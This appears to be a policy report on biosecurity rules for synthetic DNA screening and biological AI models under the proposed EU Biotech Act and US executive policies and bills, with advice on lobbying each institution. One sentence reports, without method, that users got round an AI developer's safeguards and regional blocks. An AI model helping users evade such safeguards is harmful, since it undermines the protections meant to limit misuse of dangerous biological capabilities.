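The earliest opportunity to influence the Act, the Commission's call for evidence, closed on 10 November 2025, according to AseBio. The proposal came out five weeks later, so a submission sent on the last day probably arrived too late to change much. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it had also held a wide public consultation.

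In Parliament, the committees on public health (SANT) and on industry, research and energy (ITRE) share the lead. Their rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position and negotiate on its behalf, are Vytenis Andriukaitis for public health and Wouter Beke for industry, according to AseBio's *Vytenis Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke will lead the debate*. They have produced a joint draft report, and other members have proposed many amendments to it. The Publications Office of the EU's *Amendments 603-857* alone contains 255.

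Before the deadline for amendments, an outsider needs only one sympathetic committee member to submit a proposal. After the deadline, the rapporteurs and the "shadow rapporteurs", who negotiate for the other political groups, merge competing amendments into compromises, so they are the people to approach. A short replacement text that fits an amendment already submitted is much more useful to them than a general call for more biosecurity. The committees then vote, and the full Parliament can confirm or reopen the result.

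Other committees can send opinions, which the two lead committees are free to ignore. The environment committee sent the first, according to EU Reporter's *ENVI opinion signals early resistance to Biotech Act SPC extension*. An opinion can still help a campaigner whose subject interests that committee more than it interests the lead committees, because it brings the campaigner's wording to the rapporteurs with some political support.

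In the Council, national officials go through the text in a working party, and ambassadors and ministers settle any remaining disagreements. The meetings are closed, so outsiders have to make their case to ministries in their own capitals. The health ministry may well lead on this bill, but Chapter VIII also affects the police, customs and research funders. A government's position on synthetic DNA may therefore depend on an official outside the health ministry.

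Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported a Council agreement on 17 June, but it concerned a separate directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. That directive contains no part of Chapter VIII. Around the same time, Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported that negotiations between the institutions on the main regulation were not yet properly under way and that the proposal was still awaiting translation into all the EU's languages.

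The regulation was still a proposal on 7 October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). It was very probably still a proposal in December, because Parliament and the Council would otherwise have had to finish negotiating and hold their final votes in about two months.

Those negotiations take place in a trilogue, where small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text in private. They work mainly from the positions that Parliament and the Council have adopted. An idea that appears in neither has little chance, so an outsider who wants a new duty in the law should get it into one of the two texts first. During the trilogue, outsiders can usually do no more than supply arguments to a negotiator who already agrees with them.

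Some decisions will remain open after the law is adopted. The Commission could amend Annex I by delegated act, for example to change the 50-nucleotide threshold or add a new kind of equipment. It normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments, and Parliament or the Council can then reject the act but not rewrite it. The Advisory Group would recommend changes to the annex, so a scientist on it would have repeated influence over what companies must screen for.

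The Commission probably could not add biological AI models to the annex by delegated act. The duties in Chapter VIII suit goods that a supplier sells to an identifiable customer, and extending them to a whole new industry would probably exceed what a delegated act can do.

Implementing acts set uniform details for applying a law, and national officials vote on them in a committee. The Biotech Act uses them elsewhere, such as to set up "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies can test new products under supervision. Chapter VIII does not provide for any and leaves the technical details of screening to optional guidance. Parliament or the Council could instead require an implementing act, with a deadline, that sets a minimum standard for screening. This may be the most valuable amendment available to companies and biosecurity groups that want consistent screening across Europe.

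### Who asked for what, and who got it

Biosecurity groups were involved before the Commission published anything. In 2025 IBBIS, which works on international standards for DNA screening, held a roundtable in the European Parliament with the Pandemic Action Network, Pour Demain and RAND Europe. Hildegard Bentele, a German member who was preparing Parliament's report on the future of biotechnology, also took part. The subjects included biosecurity policy and the overlap between AI and synthetic biology, according to an announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki.

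Bentele's report called for biosecurity safeguards and responsible access to synthetic biology tools. The industry committee passed it by 53 votes to 11, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs' blueprint to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors*. The full Parliament adopted it by 494 to 83, according to its *Future of the EU biotechnology and biomanufacturing sector*. The report was not binding, but five months later the Commission proposed a law with a biosecurity chapter.

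This makes it plausible that the groups helped put the subject on the agenda, but it does not show that they shaped the wording. The announcement lists topics for discussion and contains no demands to compare with the 50-nucleotide threshold or the design of the Advisory Group. The Commission also had a commercial reason to act. In its memorandum, it argues that different national rules on screening, or none, raise companies' costs and put competitors on an unequal footing, and a synthesis company with no interest in AI policy could have made the same argument.

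Industry's influence is easier to trace in the economic argument for the whole act. The Commission cites a study on the website of EuropaBio, the European industry association, for its claim that biotechnology contributed €38.1 billion to the EU economy in 2022 and supported 913,160 jobs. This citation does not show what EuropaBio wanted from Chapter VIII, or whether it got it.

AseBio also sent proposals to the Commission, but it asks for no changes in its analysis of Chapter VIII. It explains that the new duties could affect DNA synthesis companies, makers of benchtop machines, contract research firms and others. AseBio may be content with the chapter, or it may be focusing on provisions that matter more to its members.

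EUBA's *Biotech Act I*, a letter from an alliance of bioeconomy industries, is a better example of effective lobbying. The alliance thought the Commission had defined biomanufacturing too narrowly, and it welcomed an amendment to the definition in the draft report by Andriukaitis and Beke. The letter shows that the rapporteurs are willing to alter a definition, though it does not prove that the alliance caused the change. Biosecurity groups could be as precise about what counts as a suspicious order or a biological systemic risk.

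In September 2025, member states mostly urged the Commission to make biotechnology rules simpler and less fragmented. Chapter VIII meets half of that request, since it replaces differing national rules with common ones but adds new checks for suppliers. According to the headline of the Hospodářské noviny article *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy*, the aim in Prague is a support agency for science modelled on the state's investment agency.

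Austria's federal states have warned against giving the Commission ever more power, OTS reported. Their warning is about the regulation as a whole, but the Commission's control over the list in Annex I is an example of such power. Other governments may share this concern and ask for a larger role in changing the list, which would make it slower to update.

The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an official advisory body that represents employers, unions and other civil society groups, adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026. It welcomed the controls but wanted them to work more like the rules on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. A licence would then determine which users could receive products of concern.

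The Commission's text leaves suppliers to decide whether to serve a customer, although they lose a sale by refusing. Requiring customers to hold a licence would remove this conflict of interest and give every supplier the same answer about the same customer. But scientists could not order until an authority had issued the licence, and some authorities would be slow. A reasonable compromise would be a multi-year licence for the whole institution, with individual checks only for the most dangerous sequences.

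### Will biosecurity get lost in a much larger bill?

Critics have grounds to worry that negotiators will neglect Chapter VIII. The first committee opinion drew attention for resisting longer intellectual property protection for some new medicines, and EU Reporter expects a political battle over this. Companies and health systems have a lot of money at stake in that decision, and very few have as much at stake in DNA screening.

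The Austrian debate suggests the same priorities. Members from five parties discussed bureaucracy, lab-grown meat, the competition for skilled workers and the Commission's powers. OTS does not report any mention of synthetic DNA or AI. The Commission's staffing plan is also a concern. It provides for 64 full-time posts for the whole act from 2028, and existing staff would fill about ten of them. The same people would handle clinical trials, food rules, funding calls and biosecurity, and the plan does not set aside a number of posts for biosecurity.

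The screening duties also benefit from being a small part of the bill. Members of all parties in the Austrian committee broadly supported the act's aims, and duties that would struggle to pass alone may pass as part of a popular economic bill. There is no sign yet of organised opposition to Chapter VIII. Because few people are paying attention to it, a well-drafted amendment from a scientist or a synthesis company could have more effect here than in the argument over patents.

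Delay seems the more serious danger. The screening duties cannot take effect until the institutions have agreed on the rest of the Act, including the provisions unrelated to biosecurity. The articles on AI are also weaker than those on DNA, because their main duty is vague and no industry would gain from making them stricter. If negotiators want to simplify the chapter late in the process, those articles would be the easiest to weaken.

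### The second Biotech Act

The Commission split its plans into two acts, and the second will cover biotechnology outside health. In April 2026, *European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) forecast a proposal later that year on industrial biotechnology and manufacturing. Mondaq reported that work on the proposal had begun.

The plans for the second act do not include biosecurity. The Commission told Parliament that it had dealt with biosecurity in the first act, and Cast from Clay's chart of the two laws, *EU Biotech Act*, lists biosecurity and biodefence only under the first. An amendment could still add biosecurity to the second act. Industrial companies buy synthetic DNA and use AI to design enzymes and micro-organisms, so biosecurity is not far from the bill's purpose, and the second act can amend the first.

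For campaigners, though, the second act is best treated as a fallback, because a new proposal would have to go through the whole procedure again and opponents could say that legislators had only just settled the matter. It would become much more useful if the first act passed with its AI articles weakened or removed. Anyone who expects that outcome has good reason to answer the consultations on the second act now, because getting a subject into the Commission's draft is far easier than adding it later.

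## Which US federal agencies set the rules, and how can outsiders reach them?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. No federal law gives agencies broad authority over AI, in biology or in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in November. Federal rules on AI and biosecurity come mainly from the president and the agencies under him, who usually attach conditions to research money. This gives them a lot of power over universities but very little over companies that take no grants.

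### Which agencies can compel a private company

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) writes government-wide research policies, including the rules on screening synthetic DNA. It cannot fine anyone, and its policies take effect when funding agencies write them into grants and contracts. For example, a start-up funded only by private investors could train a model to design viral proteins and ignore OSTP's policies.

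The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research, and a university laboratory that breaks its grant terms can lose its funding, but the start-up has no NIH funding to lose. NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), can regulate private laboratories through the Federal Select Agent Program, which it runs with the Department of Agriculture. The programme applies to anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls it a partial exception, because federal policy otherwise does not cover most privately funded research. The programme would apply to the start-up if it held one of these pathogens or toxins, but it would not cover the start-up's AI model.

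The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for risks to national security, including biological ones. It does this under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, and promised access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can tell a company what it found, but it cannot delay a release or demand access to a model, so a start-up that expects a bad result can decline. Companies still have reasons to agree, since government testers may know things about weapons that no company does, and a good result reassures customers.

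The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, can require anyone, including private companies, to get a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, whoever paid for the work. Breaking the rules can lead to heavy fines or prison. The rules also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. However, they generally do not cover material that is freely available to the public. The start-up might need a licence to sell a controlled design tool to a laboratory in Beijing, but it could usually post the same tool online for everyone without one.

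Restrictions by country are also hard to enforce when customers use a model over the internet. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users had got round its safeguards, including blocks on certain regions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

The Treasury may soon have some power over the start-up's investors. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a rule proposed on 26 October 2026 that would ban some American investments in foreign biotechnology and require investors to report others. The ban would include investments in certain computational biology tools and software for automated experiments. The rule would apply even to investors who have never had a federal grant, but it would not restrict what an American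 company builds at home.

The White House has also sought promises from the largest developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could usefully examine how a company tests for biological misuse, but the accord does not cover small developers of protein models that have not signed it.

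For now, no agency routinely requires a company like the Boston start-up to test its model for dangerous abilities or to keep it off the internet.

### The screening framework from 2024 to December 2026

HHS issued voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In his executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told agencies to make screening a condition of funding. The White House published the details on 29 April 2024 in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

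Under the framework, a grant-funded laboratory could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the screening rules. The companies attested to their own compliance. Laboratories were due to start complying on 26 April 2025, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to the funding agencies, on 20 January. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

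The administration still supported screening. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a policy statement without legal force, called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also called for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances, and for a system that would let suppliers share information about suspicious customers. CAISI was to help evaluate AI systems for national-security risks. The plan warned that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

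The August 2025 deadline passed without a new framework. ASPR's page on the HHS website, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that an update would come. The old framework's timetable still applied, even though the White House had said it would replace the framework. Suppliers faced a harder test from 13 October 2026, when they were supposed to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

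The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, compared with three under the proposed EU Biotech Act.

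NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. Because the policy ties compliance to federal payments, a false assurance could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

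According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but thinks an attacker could use fragments too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned about the many benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it.

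The research funder Sentinel Bio, which has promoted screening for years, has similar technical worries. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that many current methods may need changes to cope with AI agents. They support screening shorter fragments but say they would move resources elsewhere if screening became less reliable.

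The policy's largest gap is that a private laboratory can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. NTI expects that suppliers with both public and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Legislation would be needed to close this gap, and bills in both chambers of Congress would do so. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the policy's duties, which fall on suppliers and their customers, do not necessarily extend to developers of the AI tools that design the sequences.

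In December 2026, the United States has a stronger policy on paper than it did in 2024, but most of it is not yet in effect. The policy is being phased in over 340 days, until October 2027. Much depends on NIST, whose duties are subject to available funding, and Endy doubts that the funding is certain. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose member companies already share a voluntary screening protocol, has not yet decided how it will apply the new rules.

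### What the July 2026 research policy requires

Screening controls what a laboratory can buy, while the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) controls which experiments it can do with federal money. The policy, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

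The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research falls into this category if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim at, achieve or substantially risk one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, or changing which hosts it can infect. Second, the result must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one is based on the research's actual or potential effects, so it can cover unlisted organisms.

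An experiment that could produce such an outcome may still go ahead after review. The lead scientist and a committee of at least five people at the university first assess the risks and benefits. If a funder is considering the project, they write a full plan for preventing dangerous work, and a new independent federal body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The funding agency then makes the final decision. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern and restricts other work abroad where oversight is weak.

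Every scientist who applies for life-sciences funding must state in writing whether the work could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If approved work turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Violations can lead to the same five-year exclusion as violations of the screening policy.

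The policy is less strict about work done only on computers. Scientists may use federal money to build biological models and design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives it no power over developers.

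The policy would not prohibit the computational part of the phage study by King and colleagues, which involved training a model on phage genomes and generating new ones. Building the phages would need an assessment, because the policy's definition of biological agents is broad enough to include a virus that harms bacteria, and a phage that kills resistant *E. coli* may have a changed host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. A reviewer would probably clear the experiment under the second test, because a phage that attacks a laboratory strain of *E. coli* seems unlikely to cause serious harm to society. The reviewer might be more concerned about a phage that infects bacteria on which farming depends.

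Limiting the rules to laboratory work protects a great deal of useful computer work, but it also lets a federally funded group publish a dangerous design as long as it does not plan to build it. The policy partly addresses this by telling universities to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Universities must judge for themselves when a model or dataset does so, and most have little experience of that.

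Privately funded projects are only partly covered. A university with federal life-sciences funding must report relevant private projects to its main funder each year. An institution with no federal funding is encouraged, but not required, to adopt similar controls, though refusing may hurt a later funding application. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous research in the country would require a new statute.

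The policy set tight deadlines, counted from 20 July: 18 October for the federal review body and 17 November for guidance to universities. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension of potentially dangerous research under the May 2025 order continues until the new system is ready, so virologists with paused projects have an especially strong reason to want the system running quickly.

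### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

Neither policy restricts the data used to train biological models. In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments should restrict a narrow band of new pathogen data, and more than 100 researchers backed the idea. Their main concern is data that links changes in a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how well it spreads or escapes immunity. A genome by itself is a long string of letters, but a model trained on thousands of measurements of what happens when those letters change could learn to predict dangerous combinations.

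The proposal sorts biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories already use. Most data would stay completely open. At the higher levels, scientists would have to show who they are and why they need the data, and might have to analyse it inside a secure computer system without downloading it. The controls would apply to new data because nobody can recall data already copied to thousands of hard drives.

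NIH could do much of this through grant terms, and it has a precedent. Scientists who use NIH money to collect people's genomic data often have to put the data in a controlled database, where a committee approves each user. A similar term could require virologists to deposit their most sensitive measurements in a controlled archive and share only a summary openly. NIH would also have to adjust its general data-sharing policy, which pushes grantees to share data openly.

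Under the July research policy, a funder could require controlled access to the data from a potentially dangerous project now, without a new government-wide rule. The project's safety plan may include controls on sharing information, and the harms that reviewers consider may include an "information hazard". Few projects would be affected, so this would be a useful trial.

Restricting data in public repositories would be harder. NIH runs GenBank, the main American archive of genetic sequences, and could refuse to post the most sensitive submissions openly. But GenBank exchanges its records daily with archives in Europe and Japan, so a restriction in one would do little unless the other two adopted it. Scientists also publish much of the data that matters most outside GenBank, in tables attached to papers or on general websites. Journals would have to agree not to require open publication.

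The restrictions face several serious objections. Nobody has shown how much protection they would give, and the later retraining of Evo 2 suggests they might delay honest scientists while only slightly hindering an attacker.

The same measurements also help scientists choose vaccine strains and spot dangerous variants early. A two-week wait for approval would be tolerable in a quiet year but very harmful in the first month of an outbreak. An emergency exception and a fast route for public-health laboratories would help reduce such delays. Scientists in poorer countries may also struggle to satisfy an American access committee, even when the virus samples came from their own patients, so the committee would need reviewers from outside the United States.

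The usual limits of grant terms matter less here than for AI models, because much of the most sensitive virology depends on public funding. A small trial seems worthwhile, because the government can lift an unnecessary restriction later but cannot retrieve data that is already public. The case for a broad system is much weaker until someone tests how much the missing data limits a model.

### How outsiders get in

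Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft and take comments before they adopt a binding regulation. Treasury did this with its investment rule and accepted comments until 7 December 2026. Grant conditions and White House policies do not normally require this, and Commerce can issue export controls first and ask for comments afterwards, so outsiders who wait for a formal draft may never see one.

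When an agency does ask for comments, the number of replies varies widely. HHS received 22 individual responses to its draft screening guidance, which was open for comment for 60 days from November 2009 (HHS, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, 2010). The White House received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan. A careful letter from a synthesis company probably had far more influence on the HHS guidance than it would have had on the Action Plan.

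Outside groups could not count on seeing a formal draft, so some wrote to OSTP early. In June 2025, a month after Trump ordered a new framework, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium sent detailed advice in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025). It asked that grant recipients buy only from suppliers that had passed a third-party assessment by 1 January 2026. The final policy replaces self-assessment with outside testing, but much later than the consortium proposed and with NIST in charge. The consortium may not have caused the change, because the AI Action Plan had also called for enforcement.

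A second group, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked OSTP for changes the office could not make alone. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the office to work with Congress on extending screening beyond federally funded laboratories. It suggested clearer authority under several laws, including those behind the Select Agent Program. The November policy encourages screening of all orders but still binds only recipients of federal money. ARI got less of what it asked for than the first group, whose request fell within OSTP's powers.

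Outsiders' best opportunity for influence now is probably at NIST, which must turn a short policy into technical tests before October 2027. It must decide how many dangerous sequences screening software may miss and how many harmless orders it may flag. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on NIST's existing benchmarks and expanding the American industry that screens orders for suppliers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. This is a real danger because the companies hold most of the data on real orders. Independent scientists can reduce it by securely sharing their own test sequences and results with NIST.

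Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines, although the new policy depends on their being secure. An engineer who could show NIST a cheap and reliable way to update a machine's screening without exposing the database would have little competition for the agency's attention.

Outsiders can have longer influence by joining expert bodies. The federal body that reviews risky research will write its own procedures and criteria, and it needs experts in fields from microbiology to cybersecurity and ethics. A member who understands biological AI models could help decide how it treats a proposal that starts from an AI-generated design. The Commerce Department has technical advisory committees that include people from industry. Companies can also ask the department for a formal ruling on whether their software needs an export licence.

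A testing agreement with CAISI is the most direct route for AI developers. A company that makes protein models could offer access in return for expert testing, and the results might influence what the government later considers normal practice. Academic groups can contribute methods, and CAISI would benefit most from tests of whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task.

Outsiders also have reason to approach OSTP's new group on AI and biology. It cannot issue orders, but it will probably shape the next revision of the research policy, due within four years. Universities should take their immediate problems to the funding agencies instead. A list of worked examples from NIH showing which computer-designed experiments need review would prevent many arguments.

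### Are federal rules quick to make and easy to undo?

The 2023 AI order shows how easily a federal rule can be revoked. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 was trained with about ten times the biological threshold, but far less than the general one.

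The duty applied whether or not a developer received federal money. Companies had to describe their training, security and safety test results, but they could still release the model. The lower threshold lapsed when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. No later federal policy has restored that threshold.

Other rules have also been short-lived. In January 2025 Commerce issued export controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but in May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce them. The previous policy on risky biological research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, but Trump ordered its replacement the day before.

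There is much less evidence that agencies act quickly. The May 2025 order allowed 90 days for the new screening policy, but it took 18 months. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding by 1 November 2025, and the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* criticized the government for missing that deadline too. In July 2026 the government was still promising to explore the question. After a president cancels a rule, agencies may need more than a year to write the next one, and laboratories have to plan their work in the meantime.

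Yet screening outlasted the order that created it and returned in a stronger form under a president from the other party. Hopkins attributes its political momentum to security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents, and companies that wanted screening rules written into law. No comparable group of companies seems to have supported the reporting threshold for biological models. Suppliers had also already built screening into their business, so they stood to lose if the government abandoned it.

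An outsider who works through a federal agency should therefore try to get the rule built into software, contracts and technical standards while the administration is friendly. A supplier that has installed verified screening and trained its staff may well keep using it after the policy changes. But it would not have to, and a competitor could save money by stopping, so both the Heritage Foundation and NTI want Congress to act.

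## What can Congress and the US states make binding?

Congress could require every US DNA supplier and AI developer to take precautions, whether or not they receive federal funding, but it has not done so. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching law on biosafety or biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program. California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but these cover the largest chatbot companies and hardly any developers of biological AI models.

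### The bills on DNA screening

The most far-reaching bill is the Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced on 29 January 2026. Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States would have to screen both orders and customers, even if the seller is based abroad. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the Attorney General could sue a company that broke them for up to $750,000, or an individual for up to $500,000.

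This would close the largest gap in the White House's screening policy, which binds only people who take federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders not covered by the policy could be quite different, because drug companies buy DNA for much work unrelated to pathogens.

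The bill is narrower than the executive policy in some ways. It sets no minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must check, and it does not explicitly require them to keep records or report suspicious customers to the police. It also covers only sellers, so a university laboratory could still send DNA to a colleague without checking anything. The proposed EU Biotech Act would not allow this.

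A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), or H.R. 3029, would not bind any company. Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, sponsored it. NIST would research better ways to test screening, protect the databases of dangerous sequences, and form a consortium of companies, universities, non-profit groups and customers. The bill authorises $5 million a year for this from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

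The November screening policy already gives NIST much of this work but no guaranteed funding, so H.R. 3029 would now be valuable mainly for its funding.

Neither bill looked close to becoming law in December 2026. H.R. 3029 passed the House in July under a procedure for uncontroversial bills. It reached the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. On 12 November NTI was still asking the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and it hoped for a law early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, when all unfinished bills expire and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

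Congress often has to start again with bills on this subject. Hopkins lists two screening bills from July 2023 that never became law, and an earlier version of H.R. 3029 from August 2024. It took almost two years to get H.R. 3029, which would not regulate anyone, through one chamber.

### From the bill to a regulated company

Suppose a company in Colorado has 15 employees and sells gene-length DNA only to private biotechnology firms. It screens nothing, and no federal policy today requires it to. If Congress passed S. 3741 in June 2027, the Commerce Department would have until June 2028 to issue rules. The company could argue for a cheaper method of checking customers during the public comment period.

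Once the rules applied, the company would have to check each order against Commerce's list of dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer was genuine. It could review established universities faster and skip the customer check for clearly harmless products. If an order might contain a dangerous sequence, the company would need a way to report it to a shared system without exposing the customer's private data. That system would look for split orders, in which someone buys one piece of a sequence from the Colorado company and the rest from its competitors.

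Auditors would then check the company's work, and testers would place disguised orders at random times. If the company failed, it would get a grace period to fix the problem. If it did not fix it, it could lose its certification, which would bar it from selling to anyone who receives federal funds. This company has no such customers, so a lawsuit would be the more serious threat. A court could order the company to stop breaking the rules and award the damages.

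The bill does not specify whether ten unscreened orders would count as one violation or ten, and the difference could be several million dollars. Its clause on lawsuits also mistakenly cites a nonexistent subsection, (a)(5)(C), for the grace period, which is in (a)(5)(B).

A more important problem is that suppliers could need two certificates, one from NIST to serve federally funded laboratories and another from Commerce to serve anyone in the country. The senators wrote the bill nine months before the White House issued its policy in November. The bill would replace voluntary federal guidance, but the policy is compulsory for grant recipients, so it would probably survive. The merged bill should let suppliers use one certificate for both purposes.

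Commerce would have to update its rules at least every two years. The public could propose sequences for the list, and Commerce could add urgent ones provisionally. These measures would help with newly discovered dangers, but no list can include an AI-designed sequence that nobody has seen. NIST would therefore develop guidelines for judging new sequences and study models that predict what a sequence does.

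### Who supports the bills, and who does not

The companies that S. 3741 would regulate are among its main supporters. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists endorsements from Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. Jason Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* why a supplier would ask for regulation. His company makes synthetic DNA and can lose orders to competitors that skip screening.

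Biosecurity and policy groups support the bill for broader reasons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American companies already follow the practices the bill would require, so the extra burden on them should be small. The campaign group ARI supports it because it is worried that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that universal screening would protect the American industry.

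AI companies also support mandatory screening. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have endorsed S. 3741, and the heads of the major AI laboratories backed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening. HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes the letter's signatories as including researchers, national security experts and former White House officials. The AI companies' support is useful, but screening would require little of them because DNA suppliers would do it.

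No company or trade association appears to be campaigning openly against mandatory screening. The clearest alternative is the House Science Committee's bill. *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents the voluntary approach as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". A member who dislikes new rules can vote for it and claim to have dealt with the problem.

Even supporters of a mandate see risks in it. It could lead to the regulatory capture that worries Hopkins, because large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. It could also become a paperwork exercise if nobody can measure whether a screening tool works. That is a good reason to fund NIST's research soon, but it doesn't justify delaying the law, since Commerce would have a year to write the rules and NIST is already working on the tests.

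### What Congress could ask of AI developers

S. 3741 does not mention artificial intelligence. It would stop some dangerous AI-generated designs when someone orders the DNA, but it would impose no duties on developers of protein models.

Other bills on AI and biology would mostly assign work to federal agencies, as the Congressional Research Service describes them. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards that make biological data easier to use in AI models. S. 3952 covers AI standards and evaluation tools, and includes measures against the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats. S. 4363 would add the risks of engineering biology to the next federal assessment of biological threats.

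Bills that make data easier to use deserve more attention from biosecurity groups than they seem to get. One of them, the Web of Biological Data Act, would help scientists train useful models by giving them a single entry point to high-quality biological data, much of it from the federal government. The bill is also the obvious place for Congress to decide whether the most sensitive pathogen data needs controlled access, and adding controls now would be much easier than rebuilding the system later.

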